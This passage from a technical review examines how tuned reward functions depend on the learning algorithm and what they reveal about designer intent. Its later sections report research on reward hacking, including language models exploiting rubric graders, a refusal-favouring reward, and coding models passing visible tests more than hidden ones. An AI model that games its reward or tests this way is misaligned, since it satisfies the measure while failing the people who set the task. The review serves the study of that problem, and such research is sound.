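At γ = 0.99, this is about 101 for the small population and 114 for the large one, so the agent should choose the small one. Subtracting 3 from every reward raises these figures to about 251 and 131, which makes the large population better again. In this example, the shift undoes the discount factor's effect on the choice. With the plain reward, the real agents got stuck choosing the smallest population nearly everywhere, much as the example suggests.

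At γ = 1 the plain reward needs no correction, because it adds up to the number of bits gained minus the number of guesses. This is the task metric apart from its sign and a term that depends only on the starting string. An extra penalty per step can only push the agent towards populations that are too large. The reversal is therefore real, but some of it would probably remain with a perfect optimiser, so it doesn't isolate an effect on learning.

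### The same rewards with another algorithm

Nguyen and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the plain and scaled rewards, at the same five discount factors and four string lengths. The scaled reward led to the better policy in 17 of 20 combinations with DDQN and in 18 of 20 with PPO, with one tie, although some of the gaps were tiny. A designer who compared these two rewards using only DDQN would have made the right choice for PPO.

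That choice wouldn't have been enough to make PPO work. PPO beat the theorists' policy only on the shortest string, while DDQN could beat it at all four lengths. The researchers then searched for better settings of seven PPO hyperparameters, which made training steadier but didn't produce better policies on longer strings. The ranking of the rewards carried over to the new algorithm and the success did not, and the reward probably wasn't to blame. (The two rewards differ only in scale, so this is an easy test of whether rankings carry over.)

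*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) reports a grid of results in which the order of the rewards did change. Local search improves a solution through small modifications, and the learner chooses which kind to try next. One reward measured improvement on a logarithmic scale, and the other encouraged rapid improvement. Two bandit algorithms, which are simple learners that track how well each option has worked, did at least as well with the logarithmic reward as with the other on both a delivery-routing problem and the travelling salesman problem.

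No reward was consistently best for deep reinforcement learning. On the delivery problem, DDQN performed about as well as most other methods with the rapid-improvement reward, but worst of all with the logarithmic one. PPO was less sensitive to the choice. The paper attributes this difference to how the algorithms use value estimates: DDQN chooses actions directly from them, whereas PPO uses them only to guide training. If so, the learning algorithm also affects how much the choice of reward matters.

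### Tuning reward weights and hyperparameters together

The reward and the algorithm's settings can interfere with each other. Henderson and colleagues reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) that rescaling rewards could change results considerably, and that the effects varied inconsistently across environments. This raises the practical question of whether someone can tune the reward and the settings one after the other.

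*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) studied this on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft quickly, making a four-legged "ant" walk as far as possible, making a humanoid do the same, and wiping dirt off a table with a robot arm. Each reward is a weighted sum of three to seven adjustable terms.

On the landing task, they mapped how reward weights and PPO hyperparameters interact. They paired one weight with one hyperparameter at a time, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents at each of the 10,000 combinations. They did this for three weights (distance, speed and tilt) and three hyperparameters, including the discount factor and learning rate. This design varies the learner's settings while holding the reward fixed, and vice versa.

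The best weight on distance in the reward shifted a lot with the hyperparameters, the best weight on speed shifted less, and the best weight on tilt hardly shifted at all. Some weight values did badly at every hyperparameter value.

For all four tasks, they also ran automated searches over the reward weights alone, the hyperparameters alone, and both together, each with the same computing budget. They scored every combination by the task metric. They ran each search five times and retrained the best combination from each run ten times. The table gives the median results.

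| Task and metric | Algorithm | Reward weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing time (lower is better) | PPO | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Landing time (lower is better) | SAC | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, distance | PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Ant, distance | SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, distance | PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, distance | SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
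| Table wiping, dirt removed | SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Tuning both was clearly better for the humanoid, and in most other rows it was roughly as good as the better of the two single searches. Dierkes and colleagues recommend it as standard practice because it took little extra computation and didn't require a good starting value for either part.

The table is weaker evidence that the two parts depend on each other, because two independent improvements would also add up to more than either one alone. For the humanoid with PPO, the default configuration scored 4,196. Adding the separate gains of 268 and 630 gives 5,094, and the joint search scored higher than that. With SAC, the default scored 3,273 and the same sum gives 6,892, but the joint search scored well below that. The maps of the landing task are better evidence because they show that the best value of one setting changes with another.

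Dierkes and colleagues say that the best performance requires using the published reward weights and hyperparameters together. They didn't publish results for the obvious test, which is to train SAC on the weights found with PPO and PPO on the weights found with SAC.

The appendix lists the best weights found for each algorithm, and for the humanoid their proportions are surprisingly similar. The default reward gives staying upright four times the weight of moving forward. In the best PPO configuration, moving forward has about 3.3 times the weight of staying upright, and in the best SAC configuration about 2.5 times. Both searches reversed the default priority, which makes sense when the metric is distance. The overall size of the reward differs more. After the scaling step, SAC's weights add up to roughly three and a half times PPO's. This compares only the two best configurations on one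 task, and the proportions don't match for the ant. But it suggests that a designer moving the humanoid reward from PPO to SAC might have to change the multiplier more than the balance between terms.

### Why automated search has a learner built into it

Programs such as Eureka automate the trial and error that participants in Booth and colleagues' study did by hand. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and the program chooses between them using the results of training runs. The designer supplies a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code.

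*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* defines the aim of the search as the same optimal reward problem, with one learner fixed in advance. The language model's only feedback on a reward is how well that learner did with it, so a search with PPO selects for rewards that work well with PPO. A search with another algorithm maximises a different quantity, so the reward that was best for PPO may no longer be the best.

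Automation also allows far more tuning. A typical search in the benchmark trains a policy on each of 40 rewards, about ten times as many as Booth and colleagues' participants tried. Having more candidates makes it easier to find a reward that happens to suit one learner, and to choose one that scored best by chance.

Some of Eureka's successors could tie the reward even more closely to the conditions of the search. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have a language model choose the reward's terms and a numerical optimiser choose their weights, testing each set of weights with a training run. They divide the work this way because language models are poor at fine numerical tuning. But the weights are also the part of the reward that changed with PPO's settings in the landing task, so tuning them more precisely may fit them more closely to one learner.

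The benchmark's appendix describes other programs that don't train a new policy from scratch for every candidate reward. One of them, ROSKA, starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. As with live tuning, a reward selected this way may give too little guidance to an agent trained from scratch.

There is also a reason to expect automated rewards to work fairly well with other learning algorithms. A language model writes its candidate rewards from a description of the task, so most of them start out as sensible accounts of what the agent should do, unlike candidates from a search over arbitrary numbers.

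### What the 2026 benchmark measured

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published search methods, and two of its own, on 21 simulated robotics tasks. Within each set of tasks, every method used the same learner. The Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm does things such as opening a drawer, and the classic MuJoCo control tasks used PPO with its library's default settings. The humanoid tasks used FastTD3, and the tasks in which a robot assists a patient used a version of PPO supplied with them.

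Nobody trained a second learner on the rewards the searches found, so the benchmark can't show whether these rewards depend on the learner, even though it is the largest comparison of its kind.

The researchers explain that they chose PPO, a modest learner, because a stronger one solves several of the Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards. On tasks like these, a reward tuned for a weak learner would probably also work with a strong one, and the strong claim would be false. This may not hold for other tasks, since changing to a faster learner spoiled the gait of Seo and colleagues' robot. The difference may lie in the standard of success. Meta-World checks only whether the drawer is open, for example, and the arm can open it in many ways.

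The researchers gave Eureka 16 candidate rewards for each Meta-World task, either in one batch or over several rounds of revision. On seven of the ten tasks, the best success rate was about the same however they divided the candidates, which also fits the idea that many rewards are good enough.

### Measuring how far a reward moves during search

In the benchmark, the researchers also tested whether repeated revision brings a reward closer to the reference reward, which is supplied with the task but isn't shown to the language model. They used the EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare two rewards without training any agents.

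The calculation starts with a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It adjusts both rewards to remove any potential-based shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted values over the sample. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, a positive multiplier or a constant have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a correlation near 0 and a distance of about 0.7. The benchmark used 1,024 transitions produced by a competent policy, so it compared the rewards in situations a successful agent would meet.

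The rewards were fairly close to the reference from the start. On Meta-World, three of the four methods tested had an average distance of about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92, and the fourth averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the MuJoCo tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

Revision didn't close the remaining gap. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in 10. The average increase was small, at most 0.06 for any method. On MuJoCo, two methods moved away from the reference, one stayed at about the same distance, and one moved closer, mainly because its first attempts at two tasks were little better than random.

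A reward's closeness to the reference reward also did not predict its score. The within-task rank correlation between distance from the reference and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached 0.4 in one direction or the other on individual tasks. The paper concludes that the search improves the trained policy without recovering the reference reward.

The searches may have been fitting rewards to PPO, but this doesn't establish that they were, because the reference is only another hand-written dense reward and many equally good rewards may differ from it. Moving away from it could even be an improvement.

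EPIC distance is also unaffected by some changes that can make a reward easier or harder to learn from. For example, the two rescaled and shifted copies of the sparse reward in Hungry Thirsty have an EPIC distance of zero from each other, but Q-learning agents did about five times as well with one as with the other at γ = 0.99. A search could therefore make a reward much better suited to PPO without changing the EPIC distance. A more informative test would be to train a second algorithm on the first-round and fifth-round rewards. If revision mostly improves the fit to PPO, the fifth-round rewards should lose much of their advantage with the second algorithm.

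### Found rewards with new seeds and new tasks

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, retrained agents on the rewards that their searches found. They used A2C with the same settings each time and changed only the seed, which determines the random draws in a training run.

Their program, LEARN-Opt, resembles Eureka, except that a language model also writes the measures used to choose between rewards. They ran both programs ten times on each of five tasks, using one seed throughout the search. Then they trained new agents on each final reward, once with the search seed and once with each of four new seeds. The table shows average scores over the ten searches for four of the tasks.

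| Task and metric | LEARN-Opt, search seed | LEARN-Opt, new seeds | Eureka, search seed | Eureka, new seeds | Simulator's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Ant, speed | 6.27 | 5.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 7.04 |
| Humanoid, speed | 4.93 | 4.46 | 4.14 | 3.99 | 5.79 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

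LEARN-Opt's rewards did worse with new seeds on all four tasks. On the cabinet task, where a robot arm opens a drawer, the average score fell by more than half. Even when LEARN-Opt was given hand-written measures of success, the cabinet score fell from 0.38 to 0.16. Cardenoso and Caarls suggest that LEARN-Opt may be overfitting its rewards to the search seed. However, the results varied a lot between searches, and Eureka's rewards didn't show the same consistent drop, even though Eureka also selected its rewards using one seed.

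Changing the random seed is a much smaller change than switching algorithms. If a reward function loses half its score when only the seed changes, a drop after switching from A2C to PPO would be little evidence that PPO was the cause. Testing a discovered reward function on a second algorithm therefore also requires retraining the original algorithm on it with new seeds.

Metoyer changed the task instead, taking a reward found by search on some tasks with keys and doors and using it to train agents on a harder task that the search hadn't used. These agents solved the new task in 4 of 20 runs, while agents in the three main comparison groups never did. Agents trained with another reward, which indicated which events mattered in that task, solved it in all 20. The found reward was therefore useful on the new task, but much less so than a reward based on knowledge of that task.

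### Fixed rewards in language-model training

Language models also show strong dependence on the learner, if we count the starting model as part of the learner. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question. They attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping of updates, which can strengthen habits the model already has. They didn't find such gains consistently in other model families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the Qwen gains to memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several of these papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, so the true gain may be a different size.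 *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) varied the starting model more systematically by using versions of one model saved at different stages of its original training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, while some later ones reached high accuracy with random rewards.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images, using the same deliberately bad reward with different algorithms and model sizes. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, a judge model classed 48% to 53% of the answers as exploiting the reward, depending on model size. With DAPO, the share fell from 67% in the smallest model to 46% in one four times larger, so DAPO exploited the reward more than GRPO in the smallest model but less in the larger one. Because the reward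 is bad, a learner that obtains less of it is better, which is the reverse of the usual situation. Nobody had tuned this reward or the random rewards for any learner, so these experiments show that a reward's effect depends on the learner, but they don't test reward overfitting.

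## What does a tuned reward say about its designer's intent?

Someone who downloads a published reward function gets a few numbers or lines of code and has to guess what the designer wanted. They can treat the reward as a specification that defines the task, as an instrument that the designer adjusted until one particular learner behaved well, or as evidence from which to infer the designer's goal with some uncertainty. These readings differ most for rewards tuned by trial and error, and they lead to different expectations about what a more capable learner will do with the same reward.

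### The reward as a specification

The advice to reward what the agent should achieve, and not how, comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. They treat the reward as the designer's way of communicating a goal. (They break the rule themselves in one example, as Booth and colleagues point out, by adding a bonus that encourages exploration.)

A reader can check a reward against Knox's criterion, which is that a perfectly aligned reward ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the people affected would. The discount factor, γ, is part of the test because it helps determine the ranking. For tasks that end, Knox recommends computing the return without discounting and treating any γ below 1 as a setting of the learning algorithm.

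Gambles make this criterion much harder to meet. In Knox's example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is right, but a car that crashes on one drive in ten has an expected return of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

This is higher than the return for staying parked, although nobody would ride in that car. The penalty for a crash would have to be about 1,000,000 for parking to have a higher return than driving any car that crashes more than once in 100,000 drives. Even that penalty might not work, because some learners clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which would make a crash only as bad as a successful drive is good.

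### What published driving rewards ask for

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this test to real rewards. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in depth, mostly by writing to their authors for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate both the return when the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and the return when it never leaves its parking place.

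Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. Six of those seven were for settings where road safety standards apply, and the other came from a racing video game. This can happen simply because rewards for progress add up. If a car receives +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for crashing, its return is 3, while a parked car gets 0.

The two rewards that passed still allowed very frequent crashes. One of them gives +1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision. If we ignore its small penalty per step, a car that collides on one crossing in 12 scores higher than one that never moves. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, by a rough estimate, and still score higher than one that never moves.

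Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would probably make the problem worse, because at γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash one minute away has about 0.24% of its undiscounted weight, while the reward for the next few metres of progress counts almost in full.

The engineers obviously didn't want their cars to crash, so these rewards are poor descriptions of what they wanted. All eight teams that described their process tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. That process tests the reward only on behaviour that the learner produces.

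Tuning can also push the crash penalty down. Suppose that a successful drive is worth 10 and that an untrained car crashes on half its drives. With any penalty above 10, driving is worth less than parking, so the agent may learn to stay put. Once the car crashes on only one drive in 1,000, driving is worthwhile with any penalty below 9,990. A designer who tunes the penalty early in training therefore chooses a value that reflects how badly this learner drives. Knox and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

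Shaping causes similar misreadings. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly rewarded behaviour that was only a means to good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Someone who took a reward for not changing lanes literally would conclude that the designers objected to lane changes, even when changing lanes would keep the car away from a pedestrian.

A tuned reward can still be a specification if every change reflects something the designer learned about the task by watching the agent, for instance that passengers hate sudden braking. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in this case. But a reader can't tell from the final numbers whether the designer added a braking penalty for the passengers or because it helped PPO converge.

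### The reward as an instrument

Treating a reward as an instrument means judging it by the behaviour it produces in the learner it was made for. Similarly, a cook whose oven runs 20 degrees cold is right to set the dial to 220 to bake at 200, even if that setting would burn the cake in another oven. The optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues builds in this idea by scoring rewards only through a given learner.

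This reading fits much of the evidence from Hungry Thirsty. The reward function [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] is the task metric in another form, although taken literally it seems to favour thirst. Whether it worked depended on the discount factor.

In language model training, too, a more accurate reward is not always more useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a reward's errors can be harmless or even helpful when they change the ranking of policies, and can slow learning even when they preserve it. One reason is that even an accurate reward gives the algorithm little to learn from if it scores everything the current policy produces nearly the same.

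Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found such a gap in creative writing. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used the judges' choices to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced better writers. Another model, which agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time, assessed the writing. The result shows that a more accurate judge can produce a worse writer, but not that reasoning was the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

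A reward used as an instrument may also suit only a certain length of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that an imperfect reward can outperform the true one for the first few passes through the data. With longer training, performance on the true measure levels off sooner and may fall. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a writer trained by one of the reasoning judges reached a rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by step 460. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train their final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. If so, designers may be using the reward outside the range in which they tested it, even if they change no other settings.

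Viewing a tuned reward as an instrument explains why it can fail elsewhere without containing a mistake. But someone who has only the reward can't tell what its designer intended, just as someone who doesn't know the oven can't work out the recipe from a dial setting of 220. This matters because designers often start from somebody else's reward.

### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes inferring what a designer wanted from the reward they wrote. Similarly, someone who reads "220 degrees" in a recipe and knows that the cook's oven runs 20 degrees cold can work out that the cook wanted 200. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer values in the environment they had in mind.

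Let R be the reward that the designer wrote and U a guess at what the designer really values. The probability of writing R, given U, is

P(R | U) ∝ exp(β × 𝔼[U(τ)]), where τ comes from π(τ | R, E)

Here E is the environment the designer had in mind, and π gives the probability of each trajectory τ when an agent is trained on R in E. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks the best reward available. Bayes' rule then turns this into a judgement about intent:

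P(U | R) ∝ P(R | U) × P(U)

In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thinks about lava, and the training map contains none. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so the reward provides no evidence about whether lava is acceptable. When they put lava on the test maps, a robot that took the reward literally often drove through it, while a robot that inferred the designer's plausible intentions from the reward and planned for the worst of them mostly went around.

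The researchers acknowledge that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good. They chose the rewards themselves, so no other designers took part.

The reward enters this calculation only through π, the behaviour it is supposed to produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the problem so that π can be any model of the agent, but they themselves assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal planner. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their method, also treats π as known. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the original method as requiring a reward that leads to near-optimal performance.

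That assumption is doubtful for a reward tuned by trial and error. The designer watched a particular learner, with all its limitations, and kept the reward that made it behave well, so π should describe that learner rather than a perfect planner.

### A worked inference

An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a task like Hungry Thirsty, a designer publishes a reward function that rewards eating and adds a bonus for drinking. A reader wants to know whether the designer cares about eating or drinking, and initially considers the two equally likely. The designer could instead have rewarded only eating or only drinking.

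The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for how much the trained agent eats and how well it avoids thirst.

| Reward | Perfect planner: eating | Perfect planner: drinking | Weak learner: eating | Weak learner: drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Eating plus drinking bonus | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Drinking only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the perfect planner works out that it can get the most reward by staying at the water. The weak learner rarely discovers food if it gets reward only for eating. The bonus gets it to drink, after which it sometimes wanders to the food and learns to eat. It never works out that staying at the water would bring more reward.

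Suppose first that the reader assumes a perfect planner, and let β = 1. To get the probability that the designer would write the bonus reward, we divide its term by the sum over all three rewards:

P(bonus | wants eating) = e⁰ / (e⁸ + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 0.0003

P(bonus | wants drinking) = e¹⁰ / (e⁴ + e¹⁰ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.50

The odds are about 1,500 to 1 (99.9%) that the designer wants drinking. Even a reader who started 90% sure that the designer wanted eating would now be more than 99% sure that the designer wants drinking.

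Now suppose that the reader knows the designer used the weak learner:

P(bonus | wants eating) = e⁵ / (e¹ + e⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 0.98

P(bonus | wants drinking) = e⁵ / (e² + e⁵ + e⁶) ≈ 0.27

The odds that the designer wants the agent to eat are now about 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. The same reward is now mild evidence for this intention, though it was earlier near-proof of the other one.

A reader who does not know which agent the designer used, and considers each equally likely, can average the two sets of probabilities. This gives 0.49 for eating and 0.38 for drinking, or 56% in favour of eating, so the reader learns almost nothing from the reward without information about the learner.

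The inference also depends on which other rewards the designer considered. With the weak learner, much of the evidence for eating is that the designer didn't choose the drinking-only reward, which a designer who wanted drinking would probably have chosen. If the designer never considered that reward, the odds in favour of eating fall from 3.7:1 to about 1.03:1. So it would help to know which rewards the designer rejected, but papers seldom report this.

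The reward that ranked first with DDQN in Booth and colleagues' experiments is a similar real case. The optimal behaviour under this reward in the farthest layout is to stay at the water, and someone who looked only at that behaviour would get the designer's intention wrong.

Knowing the learning algorithm still wouldn't prevent every misreading of the designer's intent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer's errors as random, and say that systematic errors need a different model. Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study made a systematic error by overlooking how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues see the many invalid rewards in their study as support for treating rewards as observations of intent. These rewards do support that, but they also suggest that inferring intent requires a realistic model of the designer as well as the learner. The study would be a good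 test of such inference, because all 30 participants were working towards the same known goal.

Another approach is to ask people for more evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train an agent on a hand-written reward, then ask people whether a trajectory from this agent or one from a reference policy is better. They use the answers to learn a correction to the reward. On tests with badly flawed rewards, this generally needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. So a hand-written reward can contain useful information about intent even if it produces poor behaviour.

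### When a stronger learner inherits the reward

In the invented table, the weak learner's eating score is 5 with the drinking bonus and 1 with the eating-only reward. A perfect planner scores 0 with the bonus and 8 without it. The designer was right to add the bonus for the weak learner, but keeping it became a serious mistake when the learner improved.

Trial and error may make such surprises more likely. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suggest that designers had found and removed them during tuning. But designers can remove only the loopholes that their learner finds, and a better learner might find the ones that remain.

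In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of how greater capability affects agents trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward, and in some tasks also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

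For five of the nine rewards, performance on the task metric fell as the agents became more capable, abruptly for four of them. In one traffic task, the metric was average commute time, but the reward was based on average speed. Small networks merged a car onto a busy highway, slowing the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so highway traffic kept moving quickly but the car never reached its destination.

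More capable agents didn't always do worse. In Riverraid, one reward function favored staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and agents were evaluated by the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored higher.

Yao and colleagues later trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, using a reward that checked the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The share of answers that a judge model classed as exploiting the reward fell from 42.6% in the smallest model to 18.3% in the largest, the opposite of Pan and colleagues' main trend. Still, in 54.9% of comparisons, the largest model's answer was worse than one from the same model before reinforcement learning.

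*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that model size had almost no effect on how quickly exploitation grew. The same weak model graded models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters as they learned to answer medical questions. The share of the grader's new credit that a panel of stronger models considered undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes, although the larger models also gave better answers overall.

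*SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger coding models have smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never disappears. It compares finished models, so it doesn't show what happens when the same reward is used first with a weak learner and then with a strong one. The paper suggests that stronger models are better at inferring what the tests are meant to check, which might make the trend differ from the one Pan and colleagues found in 2022. Their networks had no prior knowledge from which to infer intent, so extra capacity could only help them find behaviour that earned more reward, whether or not it was intended.

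*SimHack* (2026) reports that when exploitation becomes detectable during training depends on the learning rate, the number of sampled answers, and model size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training directly on the visible reward reliably raised it, but did not improve hidden measures of safety and sometimes made them worse.

It is therefore hard to predict from capability alone whether a stronger learner will do better or worse with an inherited reward. None of these experiments tested that case directly, because nobody had first tuned the reward on the weaker learner. The closest example is still Seo and colleagues' walking robot, which lost its natural gait when a faster algorithm was used with PPO's reward.

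### Rewarding a means as an end

Designers often reward an intermediate step to help a learner find the goal, but a more far-sighted learner may stop at that step. This kind of inherited flaw is simple enough to calculate exactly.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state worth −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount M and sends it straight back to the common state.

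Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others. Its average reward per step is

0.01 × (100 − 1) / 1.02 ≈ 0.97

Suppose a designer changes the value of the intermediate state from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the value of the goal. Under the new reward, an agent that always moves on averages about 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5 at every step. The best behaviour under the new reward is therefore to stay there forever, which averages −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible result. Any value above about 0.99, roughly 1% of the goal's value, has the same effect.

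Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. It covers any reward that mixes what the designer values in a state with what the designer expects to gain later from being there. The optimal behaviour under such a reward becomes the worst possible one when M is large enough and ε small enough, even if the second part of the reward is small, as long as it doesn't shrink towards zero. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily stay at a valuable intermediate step. P25's reward in Hungry Thirsty had much the same fault, with the water as the intermediate step.

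They consider only optimal behaviour for the long-run average and don't vary the learner. But adding a discount factor to their example shows how trial and error could miss the problem. With the intermediate state worth 5, an agent at that state faces these choices:

| Discount factor | Stay for ever | Always move on | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | about 102 | Move on to the goal |
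| 0.99 | 500 | about 203 | Stay |

A designer who tunes the reward with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can train an agent that repeatedly reaches the goal, and has no reason to suspect the 5 in the reward function. If someone later raises γ to 0.99, hoping to improve planning, the trained agent stops halfway. The behavior changes at about γ = 0.96.

Learning the reward from people's choices doesn't necessarily avoid this. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may just want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose partly by what they expect to gain later, a standard method that ignores this can learn to reward the means. The method fails in the three-state example even with unlimited data. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward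 function gave the agent reward for getting close, and the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

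## How should a tuned reward be tested, reported and reused?

Researchers often compare two algorithms by training both on the same reward. If someone tuned that reward using only one of them, the comparison can favour that algorithm. The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm and retrain the rest to see how much the component contributes. Booth and colleagues point out that if a team tuned its reward with the component in place, a drop in performance after removing it may show only that the team fitted the reward to that component.

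### How a tuned reward distorts comparisons

Suppose a team tunes a reward for an agent that has an exploration bonus. The bonus is enough to get the agent to the goal, so the team drops the shaping terms that would otherwise guide it. A second team tunes a reward for the same agent without the bonus and keeps those terms. The table gives invented scores on the task metric.

| Reward | Agent with the bonus | Agent without the bonus |
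|---|---|---|
| Tuned with the bonus | 80 | 40 |
| Tuned without the bonus | 55 | 80 |

The first team tests only its own reward, sees the score halve when it removes the bonus, and concludes that the bonus is valuable. With the second team's reward, the bonus lowers the score. When the agents with and without the bonus each have a reward tuned for them, both score 80. The first team has shown that the bonus helps with its own reward, but not that it makes better agents possible.

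Something similar happens with real results from Hungry Thirsty. One reward ranked first at a learning rate of 0.05, and another ranked first at 0.25. Raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the score by 44,000 with the first reward, by 10,000 with the second, and by 21,000 when each rate is paired with the better of the two rewards for that rate. The lower rate scores higher in all three comparisons, but its estimated advantage varies by a factor of more than four.

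Comparisons get worse if researchers also use the tuned reward to score the agents. Under participant P25's reward, an agent that stays at the water can collect a return of up to 60 in a 200-step episode. Even if every trip succeeds, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water nine steps apart collects only about 18, though it eats on about 69 steps. A paper that reported returns would therefore rank the agent that never eats above the one that does. Of the eight driving papers that used shaping and that Knox's group examined, three reported performance as accumulated reward. Returns also can't be compared between papers that use different rewards, since multiplying a reward by 100 multiplies every return by 100.

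### Writing the reward twice

Booth and colleagues propose that practitioners specify two rewards. The task reward is part of the problem and defines success. The training reward is a hyperparameter of the learner, and anyone who uses a different learner may change it. Each agent trains on whatever reward suits it, and researchers score all agents with the task reward.

The proposal follows the distinction Knox draws between the problem's discount factor γ, which determines how to score a policy, and the algorithm's γ, which is usually 0.99 or lower because learning is more stable that way. In his example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. One trip is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the agent should go left if γ is below 0.5 and right if it is above. If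 the problem's γ is 0.99, an algorithm that uses 0.4 internally goes left and correctly gets a poor score. If each algorithm were scored with its own γ, both choices would look optimal.

Knox recommends writing the task reward first and keeping any shaping in a separate function. A designer can then plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return levels off or falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping. This plot is useful for debugging, but it covers only one learner, so it can't show whether the shaping would fail with another.

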